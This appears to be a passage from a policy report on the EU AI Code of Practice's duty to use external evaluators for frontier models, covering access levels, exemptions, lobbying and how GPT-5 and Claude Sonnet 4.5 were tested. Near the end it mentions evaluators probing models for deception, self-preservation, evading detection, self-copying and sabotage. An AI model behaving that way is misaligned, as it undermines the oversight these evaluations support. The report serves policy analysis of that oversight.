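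The company may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. But it may have to run background checks on people who could get access to the weights of an unreleased model.

### How much access is enough?

People can easily disagree about what words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" require. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that providers accept as the best available, and "state of the art" means the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice.

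*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to one of these standards. It bases the levels on public reports of the access given to evaluators, earlier research and discussions with experts.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
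| AL1 | Queries only, but including the chain of thought, snapshots from training and versions without safety training | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, details of safeguards, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1 plus unrestricted fine-tuning and the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word | AL1 plus detailed evaluation methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
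| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal workings | AL2 plus full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 a release with a significant jump in capabilities. AL3 might suit a very large jump, or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. Deeper access helps because asking a model questions can cover only a tiny share of what it might do, while fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, although companies can reduce this by letting evaluators work through an API or on site. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

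The levels are a useful shared vocabulary, but how they correspond to the Code is debatable. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum the Code requires. However, the chapter calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and according to one of its recitals, companies will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. Under the researchers' scheme, this suggests that AL2 is the usual minimum for a new flagship model. They caution that best practice isn't necessarily sufficient and that people may disagree about which level a situation calls for.

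The time limit is also hard to call best practice. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 business days as a minimum, but Appendix 3.4 gives it only as an example. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 say they had about a week. That is enough time to find obvious problems by running existing tests, but usually not to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

### Outside access after release

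Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires companies to monitor a model once it is on the market. As part of this, they must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. A company can provide access through an API, on its premises, on its own hardware or by publishing the weights. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants.

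The company may not train its models on evaluators' tests without their express permission, or retaliate against the evaluators legally or technically. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would make the risk materially worse.

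Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent ban on retaliation against evaluators who test a model before release. The gap is odd because evaluators depend most on the company's goodwill at that stage.

### What does the company report?

The AI Office learns about the evaluators from the Model Report, which the company must normally submit by the time it releases the model. The report must include:

- whether and how the outside evaluators' input affected the decision to release;
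- what access and resources the evaluators had, unless they tell the AI Office directly;
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- why the company chose those evaluators or, if it used none, how it met the conditions of an exception.

For each relevant evaluation, the company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The AI Office can ask for more. These samples let its staff judge whether, say, a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test.

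If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. An interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, but doesn't have to include the external evaluators' reports. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office reads the evaluators' findings.

Companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see very little. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit because it greatly reduces public scrutiny.

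### Exception for a similarly safe or safer model

A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference model:

1. It was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, which found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
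2. The company has sufficient visibility into how the model is built, what it can do and what safeguards it has. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then pass three tests under Appendix 2.2:

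1. The company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think that the new model is materially riskier.

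Where information is incomplete or measurements are uncertain, the company must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

These conditions require the reference model's provider to have assessed it, unless the model was on the market before 10 July 2025. None of them requires an outsider to have tested it. The AI Office receives the company's comparison of the two models but doesn't have to approve it before release.

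The exception is mainly useful for smaller, cheaper versions of a flagship model, where a second round of testing might reveal little. This seems sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it depends heavily on the original assessment being right.

If the reference model later loses its safe status, for example because somebody discovers a serious danger in it, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. Meanwhile, the new model can apparently stay on the market, unless the discovery leads the company to judge the new model's risks unacceptable.

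If the exception applies to a risk, the company also doesn't have to give outsiders access after release for that risk. If the exception covers every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update the Model Report every six months.

### Exception for a failed search

The other exception applies when a company "fail[s] to appoint" a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying the evaluators it has identified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days, so other methods might also qualify. If the evaluators need another 20 business days for the tests, the company has to start searching about eight weeks before release.

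The Code doesn't specify what terms the company must offer evaluators, so a search could fail because the fee is low or the secrecy rules are very strict, even when there is no shortage of evaluators. The AI Office could object that such a search wasn't a genuine effort, since signatories accept that the chapter should be read in light of its purpose.

A company that fails to find an outside evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Each signatory already has to choose its own risk limits in advance, usually in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin below them for errors and gaps in its assessment. A missing outside evaluation is a reason to widen that margin, but the Code doesn't specify by how much.

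### A worked example

The company, models and figures in this example are invented. Northlight, a signatory, releases three models in the upper tier.

*Northlight One*, its new flagship, outscores every earlier model on biology and hacking tests, so Northlight can't call it similarly safe for those risks. Northlight decides to have outsiders test for the other two risks as well. It hires three firms, gives each 20 business days, and fixes a weakness that one finds in the safeguards against hacking. Another firm still thinks the model is too helpful to people who want to make a pathogen. Northlight disagrees and releases the model. The Code allows this as long as Northlight has judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria. Northlight must tell the AI Office whether and how the firm's view affected the decision.

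*Northlight Mini* is a smaller model that Northlight makes by cutting down Northlight One and training it further on computer code. Under Commission guidelines quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), later development from the same initial training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. Northlight can still use the exception, because the glossary specifies that these comparisons are between single versions of a model.

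Northlight One qualifies as the reference model because it has been through the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. Mini scores 31 per cent on the biology benchmark, compared with 44 per cent for Northlight One. Mini also scores lower on the tests for manipulation and loss of control, and Northlight foresees no new ways for it to cause harm, so Mini needs no outside evaluators for these three risks. But the extra training has made Mini better at hacking, where it scores 61 per cent to Northlight One's 47 per cent, so outside evaluators must test it for that risk.

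If Northlight published Mini's weights, it might need outside evaluators for biology after all. Anyone could then try to remove Mini's safeguards, which is arguably a new way for the model to cause harm.

*Northlight Two* is the next flagship and is better at biology than Northlight One. Northlight finds evaluators for every risk except biology. It holds a public call for 20 business days, but nobody accepts the work, so Northlight has to rely on its own tests for that risk.

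Northlight sets its limit at a score of 30 per cent on a hard laboratory test. It normally keeps a margin of 4 points, so a model must score below 26 per cent. Northlight Two scores 24 per cent and would normally pass. If Northlight widens the margin by 3 points because of the missing evaluation, the model must score below 23 per cent, so it fails. Northlight then has to add safeguards and reassess the risk before release. If it widens the margin by only 1 point, the model must score below 25 per cent, so it passes. Northlight could defend either choice under the Code, but would have to justify it to the AI Office.

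After release, Northlight must still offer outside evaluators access to Northlight Two, because Measure 3.5 makes no exception for a failed search. But Northlight Two can serve as the reference model for a "Northlight Two Mini". If the smaller model passes the comparison, Northlight could release it without outside biology tests too. One failed search could therefore exempt a whole family of models from pre-release outside testing for a given risk.

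### Who has signed?

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The others are Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Almawave, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It has therefore made the same promises on outside evaluation as the others, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

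Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the list of signatories. Chinese AI companies had not signed either as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code, which concerns labelling AI-generated content, not outside evaluation (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

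Many of the 21 companies may never need an outside evaluator, because the chapter applies only to providers with a model in the upper tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs and vice-chairs say they drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warn that, by some estimates, hundreds of models will pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and they ask the Commission to keep the tier small. If it doesn't, many more companies will compete for the same few evaluators, and more will fail to find one.

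### How close is this to an audit?

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the outside evaluations as an answer to the worry that companies are "grading their own homework". It quotes the requirement but omits its exceptions, and its author had given feedback on the Code's drafts. The argument is partly right for a new flagship model, because outside evaluators must now test it unless the company cannot find any. But the company still sets the level of acceptable risk and decides whether the model is below it.

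Judged by the four questions about outside checks, the duty is a well-regulated form of evaluation. The company chooses the evaluator, who must meet the requirements for qualification and independence. The Code doesn't specify who pays for evaluations before release, but the company normally will. Evaluators see the model and whatever information is appropriate for their tests. The results go to the company, and the AI Office gets any available report, as far as confidentiality allows. These terms are better than evaluators usually had under private contracts, especially because someone other than the client may read their findings.

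An auditor would also check whether the company's claims are true. Suppose a company states in its Model Report that it filters dangerous biology out of its training data, suspends users who ask for help with weapons and keeps its weights on secure servers. An outside evaluator can try to get dangerous answers from the model and may find that the filtering hasn't worked. But nobody has to let the evaluator inspect the list of suspended accounts or the servers. The evaluator may not be able to confirm that it tested the version the company released, since models can change a good deal in the last weeks before release.

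At least once a year, the company itself must assess whether its safety framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework. The Code doesn't require an outsider to take part. It requires outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and it lists third-party auditors, "if available", among those who might share responsibility for managing risk. Only the AI Office is sure to receive both the framework and the Model Report from the company, so any outside check of one against the other depends on the Office's staff.

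## What did companies and campaigners argue, and do the arguments hold up?

Microsoft and Google opposed compulsory outside assessment of AI models, while research institutes and campaign groups called for it. In 2023 the companies had a good case against a duty covering every foundation model, but their case against the narrower duty in the Code was weaker. Lobbying probably loosened some of the terms of outsiders' access, but Microsoft failed to make outside evaluation optional under the Code.

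### What each side wanted

In its paper *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (11 September 2023), Microsoft urged the trilogue negotiators to "remove references to 'independent experts'" from both clauses of Parliament's Article 28b. It said it had already committed to arranging for independent auditors to have access to "new and highly capable" models it might develop. Microsoft therefore accepted outside assessment in principle but did not want the law to require it. Like Mozilla, it read Article 28b as requiring independent experts.

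The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the same negotiations, argues for a process much closer to an audit. A notified body would assess the technical documentation and the developer's quality management system before release. Accredited auditors would help, with full access to the data and to the model through its API. The developer would have to prove that the model was safe and then release it in stages, so that serious problems could still delay or stop a full release. No official draft, not even Spain's October paper, went that far.

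The second round of lobbying, on the Code, is partly documented in the German parliament's lobby register. Two papers there carry no company name, but the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary filed them. The first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, was sent to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025 and objected to the access that outside evaluators would get after release. In the second, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent on 8 April, Microsoft recommended that the Code "encourages, rather than requires" outside assessment.

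On 17 February, Google sent members of the Bundestag a one-page list of objections titled *AI Act Code of Practice*, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Lobbying in Berlin made sense because Germany sits on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished Code.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, wanted the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, according to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025).

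### Are there enough qualified evaluators?

In 2023 Microsoft called a broad requirement for third-party audits "unfeasible in practice" because the market for them was new and short of expertise, and it was unclear who would qualify as an independent expert. It repeated the point in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* and added that researchers were still working out how to tell whether an outside test is valid. Compulsory assessment, Microsoft argued, would therefore use up scarce staff and money without a clear benefit.

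The shortage of auditors was real. The Commission had cited it in 2021, the Stanford researchers in 2023 and the Code's chairs in 2024, and none of them shared Microsoft's commercial interest.

The Ada Lovelace Institute replied that regulators could bring in independent experts while they had little expertise of their own, and that auditors and regulators would learn on the job, as the US Food and Drug Administration had. It also proposed a compulsory fee on large developers to pay for the AI Office, noting that the European Medicines Agency gets 80 per cent of its funding from the companies it regulates.

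How serious the shortage is depends on how many models need evaluating. The chairs wrote the Code's safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Suppose 15 providers each release two flagship models a year, and each model needs a separate outside evaluation for each of four risks. That makes 120 evaluations a year. If each takes 20 business days, one team can do about 12 a year, so ten teams could do them all. Teams specialise, need time to design tests and can't spread their work evenly over the year, so the real number might be 20 to 30, which is still a small industry. If 300 models a year needed the same evaluations, the minimum would be 100 teams, and Microsoft's objection would be much harder to answer.

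Its point about the validity of tests is better than its point about the number of evaluators, since hiring more evaluators doesn't help if nobody can tell a good test from a bad one. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted an EU Benchmarking Institute to develop benchmarks and thresholds, which would presumably take years. But if the science is too immature for an outsider to test a model reliably, the company can't do so either, and Article 55 requires the company to test anyway.

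### Would outsiders do a better job?

The Ada Lovelace Institute claims that self-assessments and contracted audits have "consistently been proven to be lower quality" than audits by accredited third parties or governments. It cites a review of research on the independence of financial auditors and a study of how competition for customers corrupts business practices. Both support a general worry that inspectors are lenient with clients who pay them, but neither is about AI, so they don't show how large the effect would be for model evaluations.

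The evidence also counts against the institute's own proposal. Notified bodies compete for customers too, and the provider chooses and pays them. Accreditation can limit the damage, because a lenient body risks losing its status, but it doesn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Mozilla's standard of experts with no current industry ties addresses this more directly, but if applied strictly, it would rule out most firms that evaluate models for a living and make the shortage worse.

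*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* offers several alternatives to an outside assessment. Outsiders could contribute to a company's internal tests, advise on how it handles reports of flaws, or earn rewards for finding flaws (bug bounties). These options are cheap and useful, especially after release, but none of them gives an outsider the job of judging, before release, whether the model can help with an attack.

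The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a single check before release wasn't enough, citing the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a company gaming a one-off test. It wanted vetted researchers to have continuing access to models, and a safe harbour for people who tested them in good faith.

### Is the duty too heavy for small and open developers?

In its 2023 paper, Microsoft argued that a "strict and blanket requirement" to involve experts in developing every foundation model would be disproportionate. It asked for models not deployed commercially to be exempt from several duties, including testing, and warned that open-source developers could otherwise face "insurmountable barriers". The argument is sound, even though Microsoft is not a small developer, because a volunteer project publishing a modest research model would struggle to pay for outside testing that might reveal very little.

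The European AI Forum, an industry body, and three European AI companies, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, replied to Spain's October paper with *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). They complained about costs and delays and rejected computing power as a measure of risk. But they also proposed compulsory "external red-teaming through vetted red-testers" for closed models before release, with the results going to the AI Office, and regular checks by independent auditors afterwards. Open models would have had to meet only the basic requirements for all models, such as documentation and internal red-teaming.

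For closed models, this was broader than the Spanish plan because it had no capability threshold. A start-up selling a small closed translation model would have needed vetted testers, while the developer of a far more capable open model would not have. A developer could also have counted as "open" while withholding material to protect its intellectual property and business secrets.

The exemption for open models is hard to defend when the concern is misuse. Outsiders can inspect an open model more easily, but mostly after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore wanted the rules to cover open models, with the AI Office granting exemptions to those built for public benefit. It also warned that a blanket exemption could shift the burden onto smaller firms that adapt open models for their own products.

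The Act met most of the objection about small developers by limiting the heavier duties to the systemic-risk tier. Later complaints were less convincing. In *AI Act Code of Practice*, Google objected to mandatory outside assessments "at every development step" (translated from German), which it thought contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. But the December draft, which was current at the time, required outside assessment before release and only for some of a model's risks.

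Twelve trade associations called the third draft "encouraging - but still insufficient" and too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler and closer to the law, but wanted changes to testing duties that it considered very broad and vague. These associations aren't entirely independent of the companies. Microsoft belongs to 50 organisations in Germany, including Bitkom, according to Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025).

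### Does deep access endanger secrets and security?

The December draft would have given outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access after release, along with time, engineering support and computing budgets. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft replied that this went "far beyond" existing practice, in which companies give selected assessors access under strict rules on security and confidentiality. In its April paper, Microsoft also objected to the emphasis on white-box access.

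Google's one-page paper made the secrecy argument about the information that companies would have to publish, which is a separate problem from giving evaluators access. Publishing details of a model's training reveals them to every competitor, whereas an evaluator can see them under a duty of secrecy, as notified bodies and financial auditors already do with other companies' confidential information.

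Every additional person or organisation with access to a model still adds to the risk that its weights will leak, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model without safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted that developers had legitimate concerns about privacy, security and intellectual property. It proposed "structured access", which lets people use a model while limiting how they can modify or copy it.

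The objection therefore supports setting conditions on outsiders' access more than it supports excluding them. The final Code includes such conditions, and BSA (2025), a trade association that represents Microsoft and other software makers, welcomed its protections for trade secrets. Google still warned about the exposure of trade secrets and delays to approvals when it announced that it would sign the Code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025).

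Companies can't push the security argument very far while also complaining about a shortage of evaluators, because fewer firms can meet stricter security requirements. Small academic teams may be among the first to drop out.

### Does the risk lie in uses or in models?

Microsoft argued that risks are "most often context and use-case specific" and that a model's developer can't foresee many of the ways customers will use it. It wanted developers to have to deal with "identified" risks rather than "reasonably foreseeable" ones. In its statement, the European AI Forum also appealed to the Act's focus on uses, and the French, German and Italian governments did the same a few weeks later.

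This argument is convincing for some harms. Whether recruitment software treats women fairly depends on the model, the job, the applicants' data and what the employer does with the scores, so an outsider who tests only the underlying model can't determine whether the software is fair. Microsoft made a similar case about manipulation in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, arguing that manipulative behaviour usually comes from features that companies add when they build a product, which makes it hard to measure in the model alone.

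The argument is much less convincing for dangerous capabilities, which exist before anyone builds a product on the model. One good test of the model is also cheaper than separate tests by thousands of customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that faults in the training data can spread to every product built on the model.

Microsoft accepted that some duties belong with the model's developer and preferred Parliament's rules for foundation models to the Council's plan, but it disputed which duties were suitable. Replacing "reasonably foreseeable" with "identified" would have rewarded developers for not looking hard for risks, since a company can't identify a risk it never investigates. An outside evaluator is useful partly because it may look for risks that the developer missed.

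### Can the Code require what Recital 114 leaves open?

In April 2025, Microsoft argued that compulsory outside assessments would go beyond the Act. It said the Act requires providers to evaluate models and assess risks but doesn't prescribe how, and that Recital 114 lets them choose internal or external testing "as appropriate".

The negotiations strengthen this argument. Spain proposed compulsory outside red-teaming in October 2023, but the legislators adopted the law without it. One could argue that experts appointed by the Commission should not use a code to restore what Parliament and the Council left out. The objection is serious, especially since the AI Office is likely to use the Code as a benchmark for companies that haven't signed it.

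The best argument for the AI Office's position rests on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including their sources. The recital's reference to internal or external testing concerns model evaluations, which point (a) covers. Point (b) requires a company to reach a sound judgement about the risk as a whole. If its staff lack the knowledge to do that, or have strong reasons to reach a conclusion that suits the company, an outside evaluation can be a necessary part of the assessment.

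This argument holds only in part. Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention outside assessors either, so it supports using them only where a sound assessment needs them. The argument also fits the final Code less well than the March draft, because the only outside work the final Code requires is model evaluation, which the recital allows providers to do through internal testing.

The audit requirement is easier to defend on the grounds that the Code is voluntary. Article 56 sets only a minimum for what codes should cover, and a company that dislikes the requirement can decline to sign. The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code with the requirement in it, so they evidently didn't think it went beyond what a code may contain.

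Microsoft also used recitals selectively. In February it objected to copyright provisions that "conflate recitals of the AI Act with enforceable obligations". Two months later it relied on Recital 114 to argue that the Code couldn't require outside assessment. The two positions are compatible if recitals only help to interpret articles, but in that case Recital 114 can't give companies a right to test in-house or impose a duty to hire outsiders.

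Microsoft was therefore right that the Act doesn't oblige every provider to use outside evaluators, but a voluntary code can still call for them. The recital would matter more if the AI Office rejected a non-signatory's testing only because no outsider had taken part. That provider could then argue, with good support in the text, that the AI Office was enforcing a duty the legislators never adopted.

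### Who had access to the drafters?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl documented unequal access to the drafting process. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported list of providers invited to separate workshops. About 350 other organisations could only attend the general meetings, where participants couldn't unmute themselves and had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the AI Office should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials warned that only minor changes were still possible.

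At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access to the chairs.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, June 2025) made the more serious allegation that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI auditing at The Future Society, a think tank. Both were well placed to know, but their article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the companies or date the meetings.

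Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting. One, Wavestone, helped Microsoft promote its AI products in France. Another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, which gave them some opportunity to influence what the chairs read. A public management professor whom the campaigners consulted cautioned that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

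Companies also had leverage because the Commission wanted their signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without those signatures. Euronews reported that the US government added pressure by sending the Commission a letter that opposed the Code.

Meta threatened most openly not to sign. In a confidential paper from early 2025, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and in February, months before the final text, it announced that it wouldn't sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, confirmed this in July, according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed even though the final Code still required outside evaluation, so they evidently could accept it.

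Companies may have been more concerned about copyright than about outside evaluation. A non-profit representative who followed the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

### What did Mistral and Aleph Alpha do?

Taylor Wessing reported that Mistral and Aleph Alpha pressed governments to oppose binding rules in November 2023. This is plausible, since both companies had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the report doesn't show that either company asked for outside testing to be removed.

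Publicly, however, Aleph Alpha supported compulsory outside red-teaming for closed models. On 24 October, about two weeks before the meeting at which the negotiations stalled, it co-signed the European AI Forum statement proposing this. The company may have changed its mind, or asked the German government privately for something different. It may also have seen the proposal as a way to put pressure on closed American competitors.

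Less is known about Mistral's position on outside testing. Corporate Europe Observatory lists it among the European providers involved in the Code's workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in 2025 that Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. In any case, drafts of the Act had apparently allowed in-house testers by 7 November 2023, before the governments' opposition became public.

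### Did the texts follow the requests?

Comparing requests with later wording gives a mixed picture.

| Who asked, and when? | Request | What happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Remove "independent experts" from providers' duties | Article 55 doesn't mention them |
| Microsoft, September 2023 | Cover only "identified" risks | Article 55 covers possible systemic risks |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | Third-party conformity assessment before release | Not in the Act for GPAI models |
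| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023 | A safe harbour for outside testers | In the Code, for testing after release |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | No "non-restrictive" access for evaluators | The March draft dropped the word |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | No duty to give evaluators computing budgets | The March draft added free research credits |
| Google and Microsoft, early 2025 (Corporate Europe Observatory) | Make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk | The March draft did so |
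| Microsoft, April 2025 | Make outside assessment optional | Still required, but only for model evaluations |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Take manipulation off the list of compulsory risks | Still on the list |
| Future of Life Institute, June 2025 | Require testing by qualified, independent third parties | Required, with exceptions |

A match between a group's request and the final text doesn't prove that the group influenced it. The Future of Life Institute got much of what it wanted, but drafts of the Code had called for outside testing since November 2024, long before that version of its register entry. Microsoft asked negotiators in a 2023 paper to remove outside experts from the Act. That request doesn't easily explain their absence, because five weeks later Spain proposed a much stricter outside check, which was dropped because of something that happened after that.

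There is better evidence that complaints led to the change to "non-restrictive" access, because the chairs themselves said so. Microsoft is known to have complained in writing, at least to the German government. Others may have objected too, so Microsoft's complaint was probably one of several causes.

The campaigners found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording on discrimination, and the next draft made the change the companies wanted. The identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, but it doesn't show why the chairs agreed to the change. The change affected outside scrutiny because a provider needs outside evaluators only for the risks on its list, so if it leaves discrimination off, nobody outside has to test for it.

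Microsoft also proposed that the Code *encourage* outside assessment when three conditions all held: the model posed additional risks, the company lacked in-house expertise, and it could find a qualified assessor. In the December draft, either of the first two had normally been enough to require an assessment. Microsoft's version would rarely have affected a large company with its own experts. The final Code didn't adopt it.

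Commentators disagreed even about whether the changes strengthened or weakened outside audits. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned that the March draft had weakened them. That is a fair criticism of the draft's exemptions, but not of the range of risks that outsiders had to assess.

The last change, between March and July 2025, is the hardest to explain. The chairs narrowed outside risk assessments to model evaluations. Microsoft had asked for a more drastic change, and its German subsidiary sent the economics ministry two more papers in June. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right, a few US companies could also see the latest text during this period. The timing makes it plausible that companies influenced the chairs, but the chairs may have had their own reasons, such as doubts about the duty's legal basis. Minutes of the provider workshops might help explain the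 change, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the other participants never received them.

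## How has the duty been applied and enforced since August 2025?

OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders test their new models in the months after the Code appeared, but the public can't tell whether the tests met the Code's terms. The Commission sent its first formal questions about outside testing in late August 2026. By 4 December it was reportedly preparing proceedings against both companies, but no model evaluation, order or fine was publicly known.

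### Who tested the models of 2025?

For its AI Safety Index in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the outside testing of eight models, each from a different company, with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code. It relied on the companies' publications, such as system cards (reports on a model's tests and risks), and their answers to a survey, so some details are the companies' own claims. The table covers the five models with reported outside tests. The figure of about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from its evaluators.

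| Model | Outside testers | Risks tested | Deepest access reported | Longest test | Publication of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Misalignment, such as deception and self-preservation | Pre-release snapshots through an API | About a week | Evaluators may publish after company review; Anthropic wrote its own summary |
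| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine groups, including METR and two government institutes | Biology and chemistry, hacking, loss of control, weak safeguards, psychosocial harm | A version without safety training or filters | Two to three weeks | Company review of pre-release work; METR published its full report |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Not named | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomy, societal risks | Queries with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Google's experts rated the harms and wrote internal reports |
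| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not named | Not reported | A version without safety training or filters | More than five weeks | Evaluators may publish after company review |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | A Chinese state institute | "General safety issues", scheming, hacking | A version without safety training or filters | Not reported | Evaluators may publish freely after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not signed the Code. Google and xAI released their models before the Act's duties began in August 2025, so GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the only models in the table that show how signatories behaved afterwards.

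OpenAI's testing was the best documented. SecureBio tested GPT-5 for biological risks, and Pattern Labs tested whether it could evade detection, attack simulated networks and exploit software flaws. METR looked at whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself without permission or sabotage work. The British and American government institutes tested the model on hacking, biology and chemistry. Other groups tried to get round the safeguards.

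The ninth tester was Microsoft's red team. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, so it would have trouble meeting the Code's definition of an independent evaluator, which rules out financial dependence. OpenAI didn't need Microsoft to qualify, since several other groups covered similar risks, but a long list of testers can be misleading when some of them may not qualify as independent.

No outside evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release, which is less than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example. The tests also finished after OpenAI had deployed the model widely inside the company. The Code allows this because its deadline is release to the market, but an outsider who found a serious problem would have found it when many employees were already using the model.

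For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both named evaluators studied misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions), which the Code places under loss of control. The institute lists no outside tester for biological weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, three risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic may still have complied, for instance if it judged the model similarly safe to an earlier one for those risks. Its reasons would be in its unpublished Model Report. GPT-5's longer list doesn't include a clear test for harmful manipulation either.

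Companies also kept considerable control over what the public learned. OpenAI's evaluators could publish their tests of the released model without approval, but a confidentiality agreement covered their tests before release. OpenAI had the final say over which of their findings appeared in its system card. Google paid its evaluators but didn't name them, so outsiders couldn't check their qualifications or other ties to the company.

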